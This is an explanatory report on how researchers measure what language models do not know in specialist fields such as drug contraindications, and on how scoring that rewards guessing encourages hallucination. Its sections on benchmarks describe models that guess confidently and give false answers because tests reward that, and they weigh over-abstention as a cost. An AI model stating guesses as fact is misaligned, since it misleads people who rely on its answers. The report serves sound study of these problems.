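# Detecting what a language model does not know in specialist fields with little data

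## What a knowledge boundary is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation. This works well when the training text stated the answer many times. When the text hardly mentioned the answer, the model still produces a likely continuation, usually a fluent one, and a reader often can't tell the two cases apart. A model's knowledge boundary is the point where its reliable answers stop. Researchers try to find this boundary and to build systems that decline to answer past it.

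People with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, because it can make the weakness worse. A model asked which patients should avoid the drug might wrongly answer "people with asthma" in the same tone it would use to name the capital of France, and only a reader who already knew the answer would notice. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) turned 600 contraindications (conditions in which a patient must not take a drug) into questions with five options, so random guessing scores 20%. They tested five versions of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on what a drug treats but only 5.0 on who must avoid it, where it stayed close to guessing.

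Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, without being given a document. The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model can answer reliably from those it cannot. Abstention is declining to answer because the knowledge is missing, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. Over-abstention is declining a question the model could have answered correctly. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In this report, "knows" refers only to how a model performs on questions and does not imply belief or understanding.

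### Known under any wording, under some, or under none

A model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rephrases it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, build their definitions around this. They represent a piece of knowledge *k* by the set *Q* of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A tester can only ever try some of these, a subset *Q̂*. The model passes on a pair (*q*, *a*) if the probability it gives to the correct answer, P(*a*|*q*), exceeds a threshold ε. That yields four types:

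| Type | Condition | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | P(*a*\|*q*) > ε for every pair in *Q̂* | The model passes under every wording tried |
| Prompt-sensitive known | P(*a*\|*q*) > ε for some pair in *Q*, but < ε for some pair in *Q̂* | Some wording brings the answer out and a wording that the tester tried does not |
| Model-specific unknown | P(*a*\|*q*) < ε for every pair in *Q* | People know the answer and this model lacks it |
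| Model-agnostic unknown | *Q* is empty | Nobody knows the answer, so no model can pass |

The survey defines three nested boundaries around these types. The outward boundary contains what the model gets right under every wording tried, the parametric boundary contains what at least one wording could elicit, and the universal boundary contains everything that people know. Testers observe the outward boundary in experiments. The parametric boundary is much harder to establish because *Q* is infinite. A tester would have to try every possible wording to show that a model lacks a fact, so any such conclusion is provisional.

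The prompt-sensitive group is surprisingly large for encyclopedic facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four free-standing questions about it, two in each direction (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without intermediate reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded, against 84.6% for popular pages.

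Rayeed and colleagues instead think their models miss contraindications because ordinary prose seldom states them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 14-billion-parameter model is small, and small models do lack facts in Calderon and colleagues' data. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Wikipedia also states all the facts they tested. The 95–98% figure may therefore not hold in a specialist field, so it needs to be measured there.

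### Sorting questions into known and unknown

To study the boundary, researchers need a label on each question, and the standard way to get one is to ask many times and count. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give the clearest recipe. Their model was PaLM 2-S, a Google model of 2023, and their questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For every prompt they took one "greedy" answer, made by always choosing the likeliest next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which the choice of words has some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question. They compared each one with the reference answer and sorted the questions into four grades:

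| Grade | Condition | Example question (reference answer) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, a sampled answer sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
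| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The grades do seem to reflect what the model knows. When the researchers trained it further on other questions, it answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whichever training set they used. After most of the runs, it answered over 95% of the HighlyKnown ones correctly. Using fewer than ten prompts made the labels less accurate, because more of the questions labelled Unknown turned out to be answerable.

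Exact-match grading can mark correct answers as wrong. Gekhman and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly. When they checked 100 answers that had failed this test, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. This problem will be more common in a field where one drug goes by several names. Questions can also be ambiguous. The United States has several places called Benedict, so a model could fail the question about Benedict even if it has learned where each of them is.

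The recipe also needs a reference answer for every question, which in a specialist field means paying an expert. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, avoid that cost by using the lowest probability the model gave to any token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. They label the question "unknown" if this probability is below one cut-off, label it "known" if it is above a second, higher cut-off, and discard it if it falls between the two. This method labels a question "known" even when the model's answer is confidently wrong, which is the error one would most like to catch.

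### Why the cut-off is partly arbitrary

According to the shares in the table, PaLM 2-S knew 24% of the questions if "known" means HighlyKnown, and 64% if it means anything except Unknown, which is how Gekhman and colleagues use the word. Both figures come from the same 170 answers to each question.

Under the lenient rule, a model can even get credit for knowledge by guessing. If it picks at random among 50 diseases, one of which is the right answer, each sample has a 0.02 probability of being right. The chance of at least one hit in 160 independent samples is then 1 − 0.98^160, or about 96%. Real samples from one model repeat each other a lot, so the true figure will be lower, but drawing more samples still makes the model more likely to pass. Calderon and colleagues use a far stricter rule, which requires a majority of eight sampled answers to be right on each of four questions about the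 fact. The guesser would practically never pass. The stricter rule is also noisy, however. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time gets a majority of eight right in only about 59% of attempts, so two runs of the same test can easily give different results for that question.

The better rule depends on what the label is for. It makes sense to count weak traces of knowledge when studying what training stored in a model's weights. Someone deciding whether a model may answer drug questions unsupervised should use the strict rule, and probably a stricter one than any used in the work discussed here.

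The measured boundary depends even more on the method than on the threshold. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One asks the model for a confidence score and compares it with a threshold tuned on development questions. When the researchers applied this method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and shuffled the answer options, only 20% of the questions flagged as gaps before or after the shuffle were flagged both times. Another method adds "none of the above" to the options and treats choosing it as a sign of missing knowledge. With Mistral-7B, this method and the confidence score reached the same verdict on 7% of everyday common-sense questions and 54% of academic questions. Some of the disagreement arises because one method flags far more questions than the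 other, so it doesn't show that both are noise. But a claim like "the model knows 60% of this field" is hard to interpret without knowing the method and threshold used.

A correct answer does not prove that a model knows the material either. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a test of open models on the Spanish examination for entry to specialist medical training, models often reached the correct answer by rejecting another option for a wrong reason. One model, for example, reasoned wrongly about pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause of digital clubbing (swollen fingertips). The models' confidence did not reveal these cases. The exact rate is uncertain because the language model that judged the reasons sometimes misread negatively worded questions and counted too many reasons as wrong. Still, the answers counted as "known" on a multiple-choice examination can include some that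 the model could not justify if questioned further.

### Three kinds of scarcity

People call a field "data-scarce" for three quite different reasons.

Gaps in the knowledge stored in a model's weights come from a shortage of training text, which need not affect a whole field. Medicine and law are among the best-documented subjects, but a rare disease may have only a handful of case reports, and a town's bylaw may exist in one official copy that no commentator ever discussed. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a study of diagnosis through simulated conversations with patients, the baseline system correctly diagnosed 56.3% of cases with common diseases and 37.1% with rare ones. Missing facts may explain only part of this drop, because diagnosis also takes reasoning and good questions to the patient. Text can also be scarce within a well-covered topic. Rayeed and colleagues searched Wikipedia and research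 abstracts for 574 drugs and found that these sources named 29% of the sampled conditions the drugs treat, but only 16% of the sampled contraindications.

A model may know a lot about a specialist field, but with few labelled questions nobody can show where its knowledge ends. Zhao and colleagues set aside 1,000 questions per dataset just to tune their methods, which is feasible for university-level multiple choice but not for, say, the customs law of a small country. Small test sets also give imprecise estimates. If a system answers 35 of 50 questions correctly, its measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

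Retrieval, which means looking up passages and giving them to the model, is limited when there are few documents to search. In the database they used, Rayeed and colleagues found no official label from the FDA, the American drug regulator, for 102 of their 574 drugs.

The three kinds of shortage do not have to occur together. For many contraindications, there is little general text, but the official label states the fact plainly and a curated database supplies reference answers. Only training text is scarce in such a field, so retrieval is the obvious fix. For the bylaw, the document may be easy to search even though no test questions exist.

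### Scoring a system that may decline

Ordinary accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. System A answers all of them, getting 40 right and 60 wrong. System B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 50, including 5 it knew. System A has the higher accuracy, 40% against 35%, although System B gives 45 fewer wrong answers.

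| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 40/100 = 40% | 35/100 = 35% |
| Precision when answering (right ÷ answered) | 40/100 = 40% | 35/50 = 70% |
| Over-abstention (known but declined ÷ known) | 0/40 = 0% | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| Wrong answers on unknown questions | 60/60 = 100% | 15/60 = 25% |

A is more accurate, but B made a quarter as many false statements while giving five fewer correct answers. B is clearly the better system for most medical or legal purposes. Benchmarks have begun to reflect this in their scoring. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, deducts points for wrong guesses.

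A single score for this ability can mislead in a field with little data. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether it knows how to solve a problem and count how often its yes or no matches whether its answer was right. If each abstention counts as a "no", A scores 40% and B scores 80%. But a system that abstains on every question scores 60%, and it would score 90% if the model knew only 10 of the 100 questions. Chen and colleagues instead score known and unknown questions separately and average the two results, which gives A 50% and B 81%. Their method is much safer where a model knows little, because a system that always abstains scores 50% however little the model knows.

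Many systems attach a confidence to each answer and abstain when it falls below a set confidence threshold. Three measures judge such numbers. Calibration is agreement between confidence and results: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which *AwarenessBench* also uses. It sorts the answers into ten equal-width bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

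ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A wrong answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one at 0.6 adds 0.36. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

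Calibration error and Brier score can rank two systems differently from AUROC. Suppose System A answers 100 questions, gets 40 right, and reports 40% confidence on every answer. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no confidence threshold could help it decide when to abstain. Now suppose it gives the same answers but reports 97% on every right one and 92% on every wrong one. Its calibration error rises to 0.54 and its Brier score to 0.51, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 95% would remove all 60 mistakes and keep every right answer. The first version is better for a user who reads the percentages, while the second is better for a developer building a system that abstains, provided there are enough labelled questions to find that threshold.

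### When the model also has documents

Developers commonly change how a model responds at the boundary by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a chosen set of examples. To teach it to abstain, they can take the questions labelled unknown and replace the reference answers with "I don't know". The labels apply only to the model that was tested. A larger model may easily answer a question that PaLM 2-S could not, and training it on PaLM 2-S's labels would teach it to decline questions it can answer.

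Retrieval leaves the weights alone. The system searches a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the prompt. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models for Trustworthy Information Access*, present it as the remedy for questions that the weights cannot answer but some document can. With retrieval, there are four situations:

| | Passages supply the answer | Passages do not supply it |
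|---|---|---|
| Model knows | Answer | Answer from the weights and disregard the passages |
| Model does not know | Answer from the passages | Abstain |

Retrieval is most useful when the model does not know the answer and the passages supply it. When a passage stated a contraindication, the models in Rayeed and colleagues' study used it as well as they used a stated benefit, and using official drug labels for safety questions raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the label contained the fact. The cases in the right-hand column, where the passages lack the answer, are harder because irrelevant passages can lead a model to abandon an answer it would otherwise have given. The correct behaviour in the top right cell, where the model knows the answer but the passages lack it, depends partly on policy. A hospital may prefer a tool that never answers without a supporting document. Declining is then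 correct, but a test that only compares answers with the model's unaided knowledge would count it as over-abstention.

Testing a system that searches for passages to help a model answer requires two labels per question, one for whether the model can answer without passages and one for whether the passages contain the information it needs. Without the second label, a tester may mistake a failed search for a failure of the model, and without the first, may attribute an answer to the search when the model already knew it.

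## Why rare facts produce errors and when a guess pays

A language model trained on error-free text can still make false statements. Developers first pretrain a "base model" to predict the next word, then post-train it to be an assistant that answers questions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that pretraining by itself pushes a model towards false statements about facts that its training text rarely mentions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that respond to questions. It also argues that the false statements survive post-training because most of the tests developers use to compare models give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

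### Judging an answer and producing one

The 2025 proof begins with the task of deciding whether a statement, such as "Ana Ruiz was born on 9 May", is valid. This looks easier than answering questions. Half of the statements come from real text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as rejected otherwise.

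Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does badly on this test must also make errors when it writes statements of its own:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the validity test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and an error is any plausible statement that contains at least one falsehood. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements from the accepted group and how often real text contains them.

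The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. It can accept a falsehood, which the test contains with probability 1/(2|E|) but the model writes with a probability above 1/|E|, so more than twice as often. It can also reject true statements because it gives them low probabilities. If it rejects many and δ is small, it has to write low-probability statements about as often as real text contains the rejected truths. Few of the low-probability statements it writes can be true, since there are at most |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest are false.

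If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring any of the 365 possible dates, 364 of which are wrong. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, and so rejects them all. Half of the test items are true, so rejecting everything gives an error rate of one half. The formula then gives 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, which is also the share of dates that are wrong.

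A model that always says "I don't know" about this birthday makes no errors, and the formula allows for that. If real text always gives a date when the question comes up, a model that always abstains is so poorly calibrated that δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Calibration here means how closely the model's probability of writing a particular set of statements matches their actual frequency, not how well its stated confidence matches its results. Pretraining keeps the calibration error δ small almost automatically. If a base model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training would normally have done this already.

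### Counting the facts that appear once

We can estimate how many facts a training text leaves out, even though we can't list them. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. More exactly, the share of the sample made up of items seen once is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, in which 200 people's birthdays appear once each and 100 people's birthdays appear eight times each. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is 200/1,000, or 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people the text doesn't mention. If people then ask a calibrated base model for birthdays in the same proportions, it will have no information for about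 20% of the questions and will get nearly all of those wrong. In a field where 900 of the 1,000 statements appear only once, the same reasoning gives an error rate of about 90%.

These errors concern facts that the training text never stated, so the bound would hold even if a model remembered every singleton perfectly. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises all its training facts, stays calibrated, and errs at no more than about the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound in general. Real models also fail to retain some facts they have seen, which adds errors that the bound does not cover.

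The full version of the bound subtracts three terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The table applies it to birthdays, with 364 wrong answers each and δ set to zero.

| Singleton rate | Training statements | Guaranteed error rate |
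|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 billion | at least 18.9% |
| 20% | 1 million | at least 7.7% |
| 90% | 1 million | at least 77.7% |
| 90% | 10,000 | no guarantee |

The last row shows that the theorem is hard to apply to a field with little text. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, which cancels the whole singleton rate, so the 90% is an estimate rather than a proven minimum. The model may still be unreliable in such a field, because the constants in the proof are generous and Turing's estimate is fairly accurate at that sample size. The bound is also weak when there are few possible answers. On a question with five options, 2/|E| is already 0.5.

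### What the bound assumes

Birthdays suit the theorem because nothing else about a person predicts them. The proof requires arbitrary facts like these, but much specialist knowledge is only partly arbitrary. Related drugs often share contraindications, so a model may correctly infer a contraindication it never read about. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts that follow even a mild pattern.

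*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, examines how much the original result depends on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely, on average, to appear in real text. It separates two claims in that result, that a calibrated model must make some false statements and that it makes them at about the rate at which real text states facts missing from its training data. Both claims require an error term to be small. Under the assumption, this term is on the order of the number of true facts divided by the number of unseen statements. For 1,000 people's birthdays, that is about 1,000/364,000, or 0.3%. Without the assumption, the term grows by a factor equal to the number of training documents. With 1,000 documents, it would be around 270%, and the bound would be uninformative.

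The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often it appears in the training text, which is usually not true in professional use. A pharmacist has little need to look up the contraindications of drugs she dispenses every day, so she will ask more about the rare cases, where the model does worse.

Some errors have causes other than rarity. Scholarly references should have a low singleton rate because authors, publishers and indexes all repeat them, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. A model can also be badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A low singleton rate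 is therefore not evidence that a model is safe to use in a field.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They decided against using the bound as an equation to predict a model's error rate, because the coefficients varied a lot between model types, model sizes and datasets. They found that deliberately miscalibrating a model, so that it concentrates probability on facts it has learned well, reduced hallucination. These results support the direction of the theory, but they do not justify estimating a particular specialist tool's error rate from a count of singletons.

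### Does it matter for the models people use?

One could object that hardly anyone queries a base model. Post-trained models don't have to be calibrated, and the theory implies that they shouldn't be. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial counterexample of a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

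Post-training can teach a model to abstain rather than make errors, as the objection says, but it can't teach the model an arbitrary fact that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. In the first birthday example, the best possible model answers about 80% of the questions correctly and abstains on the other 20%. In the field with 90% singletons, it answers about 10% and abstains on the rest. Such a model would avoid errors but be nearly useless without documents to search. The singleton rate is therefore better read as an estimate of how often a model working from its weights alone must abstain or guess than as a bound on its errors.

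### Why tests reward guessing

Whether a model guesses depends partly on what its developers reward. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer containing a false statement.

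The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, compares two of OpenAI's smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

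The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *p* points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, then answering has an expected score of *c* − *p*(1 − *c*). This is above zero only when

*c* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

With *p* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with *p* = 9 it is 0.9. A model that is 70% sure should answer in the first case, for an expected gain of 0.4 points, and abstain in the second, where answering would lose 2 points on average. (The 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.)

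### Setting the threshold from real costs

Points are hard to relate to professional work, where the costs are time and harm. When a tool abstains, someone has to look the answer up, and that check is needless if the tool would have been right. Take the cost of one check as the unit, and suppose that relying on a wrong answer costs as much as *k* checks. Abstaining then costs 1, while answering costs *k*(1 − *c*) on average. Answering is cheaper only when

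*c* > 1 − 1/*k*

This is the same rule in different units, with *k* = *p* + 1, because compared with abstaining, a right answer saves one check and a wrong one wastes *k* − 1.

| Cost of a wrong answer, in checks (*k*) | Equivalent penalty in points (*p*) | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99 | 99% |

If missing one contraindication is as bad as having to do 100 checks, a tool whose confidence about contraindications never exceeds 95% should never answer questions about them. This calculation assumes that people act on the tool's answers without checking them. If they check every answer anyway, the tool saves them no checking, however high its confidence.

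Both formulas above are special cases of a rule much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave this optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, the system should abstain whenever the expected loss from a prediction exceeds the loss from abstaining.

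Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, but in practice a system has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. If a model reports 95% confidence on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, it will answer all of them under a 90% threshold, and with *p* = 9 each answer loses 2 points on average. A threshold that works for common drugs may fail in this way for rare ones.

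### Would different grading be enough?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They call this an open rubric. To test it, they ran four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a consistency check in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

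| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with *p* = 1, scoring not stated | Score with *p* = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when each wrong answer lost a point. This is good evidence for the claim about incentives, because a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that removes many errors.

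It is weaker evidence that stating the penalty will fix a model's behaviour. Stating it helped all four models, but when the penalty rose to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A new scoring rule can expose this overconfidence and give developers a reason to reduce it, but they still need a method for doing so.

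Critics have also asked whether benchmarks are the main cause. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* places the incentive to guess in pretraining, where it says a correct guess is rewarded and a wrong one goes unpunished. This is close to the first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, but it describes the training loosely. Pretraining does penalise a model for putting probability on the wrong word, because that leaves less for the right one. It rewards an accurate spread of probabilities, and the false statement appears when the model picks one answer from that spread and gives it without expressing the uncertainty. If the essay is right about where the habit of guessing starts, better benchmarks would still matter, because they influence how hard developers work to remove it after pretraining.

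Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, objects on commercial grounds that the norms that reward false assurance can change only if companies revise the promises on which the industry has grown. The theory does not answer this objection. A company that sells a tool as able to answer anything has a reason to keep it answering, whatever the benchmarks measure. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in an explanation that places much of the blame on shared benchmarks, but anyone can check the paper's proofs and its count of benchmarks.

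Overcorrecting is also a risk. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, warned that a model that says "I don't know" to every question is not very useful. Penalising wrong answers in scoring partly addresses this, because a model that always abstains scores zero, and any model that answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold will score higher on average. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of all three papers on the theory, was more cautious in the same article about changing pretraining, saying that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction at that stage could have other undesirable consequences.

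The 2026 paper also acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who builds a tool for a single profession can set one for them, because the harm from a wrong or missing answer is easier to estimate there. Checking that the tool meets the threshold is harder when labelled questions are scarce, because a small test set gives only a rough estimate of the tool's precision.

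## How much training text a field has and what models know of it

The singleton bound predicts more errors on facts that the training text rarely states, but it is a theorem about idealised models. Researchers have tested the prediction on real models by comparing accuracy with the amount of relevant text. Most of these tests show only correlation. In a few, researchers changed the training text and measured the effect, which is better evidence of cause.

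### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that might have taught a model each answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were all the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, found with entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the accuracy of the open model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000.

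The count of relevant documents is noisy. When the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. A count of ten may therefore mean that only three or four documents state the fact. Counting mentions of the subject alone, or the answer alone, was worse, and these counts had no correlation with accuracy where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

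This curve is a correlation, and questions about rare facts might just be harder. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

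The experiment is good evidence that models know common facts because the training text repeats them. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, since the first model knew so few of them that deleting the documents could hardly make a difference. It also can't show how much a few extra documents would improve a model's knowledge of a specialist field.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the web discusses it. They tested models on PopQA, a dataset of 14,000 questions they generated from Wikidata. Page views are easier to obtain than a count of names across billions of words, which takes a lot of computation and is prone to error. OpenAI had not released the training text of GPT-3, one of the models they tested, so they could not count names in it. A system can also look up page views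 before it answers, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' count requires knowing the answer.

GPT-3 answered 35% of all the PopQA questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. This link between popularity and accuracy is only a correlation, and it varied with the kind of question. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was obscure, probably because a name often suggests the country.

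Both groups doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to be competitive on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for encyclopedic facts. In Calderon and colleagues' data, Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall about 60% of all the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages. However, the two studies used different questions, and the extrapolation varied only the number of parameters, while developers have since changed much else.

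### Missing from the training text, or not learned from it?

A low score can mean either that the model never saw the fact or that it saw the fact and failed to learn it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Russian search company Yandex, describes an attempt to tell which. The developers retrieved useful web pages for questions in their factual tests and confirmed that training on those pages raised the scores. They then checked whether their existing training text contained those pages.

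| What had happened to the useful page | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| The developers never collected it | 41% |
| They collected it, but a filter discarded it | 24% |
| It was in the final training text | 35% |

The table gives shares of pages, and a fact on a discarded page may also appear on a page that the developers kept, so it does not show that 65% of the missed facts were absent from the training text. It does show that a fact can be scarce in the training text without being scarce on the web. One filter, a small classifier, had been rejecting pages that a larger classifier rated highly, and adding those pages back gave the most consistent gains.

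Kandpal and colleagues expected little benefit from more varied sources, because the document counts for TriviaQA questions were very similar across five text collections. Yandex's results suggest that a targeted search for text can help more. Yandex kept the model design and training length fixed and changed the mixture of training text, which raised the model's score from 38% to 45% on an expert law test and from 55% to 59% on a medical one. This was an intervention, but the new mixture also included rewritten and artificial text, so the gains can't be attributed to the newly collected pages alone.

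Rewriting matters because a model may not learn a fact from a page it has seen. In one experiment, Yandex varied only the form of the same source pages. A model trained on repeated copies scored 59.5% on questions from Wikipedia, and adding rewritten versions and question-and-answer pairs raised the score by 6.9 points. But when the developers added this material to a much larger collection and trained for longer, the expected gains did not appear. They attributed this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. Rewriting a wider range of pages helped, but more passes over the same text did not. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), also describes learning from small specialist collections after pretraining as highly data-inefficient, and proposes generating varied text from them.

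The legal text in Yandex's web collection was mostly about criminal and international law, while users more often asked practical questions, including about administrative law. The base model correctly reproduced the text of an article of Russian law in only 6% of cases when given the article's number. It may have learned what other articles say without learning to recall them by number, so this result does not prove that the other 94% was absent from the model.

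What a developer should try depends on whether the model has encoded the facts it fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering raised its recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Across the models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the unencoded ones. If a specialist field is missing from the training text, more reasoning is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the model needs to be given documents about the field.

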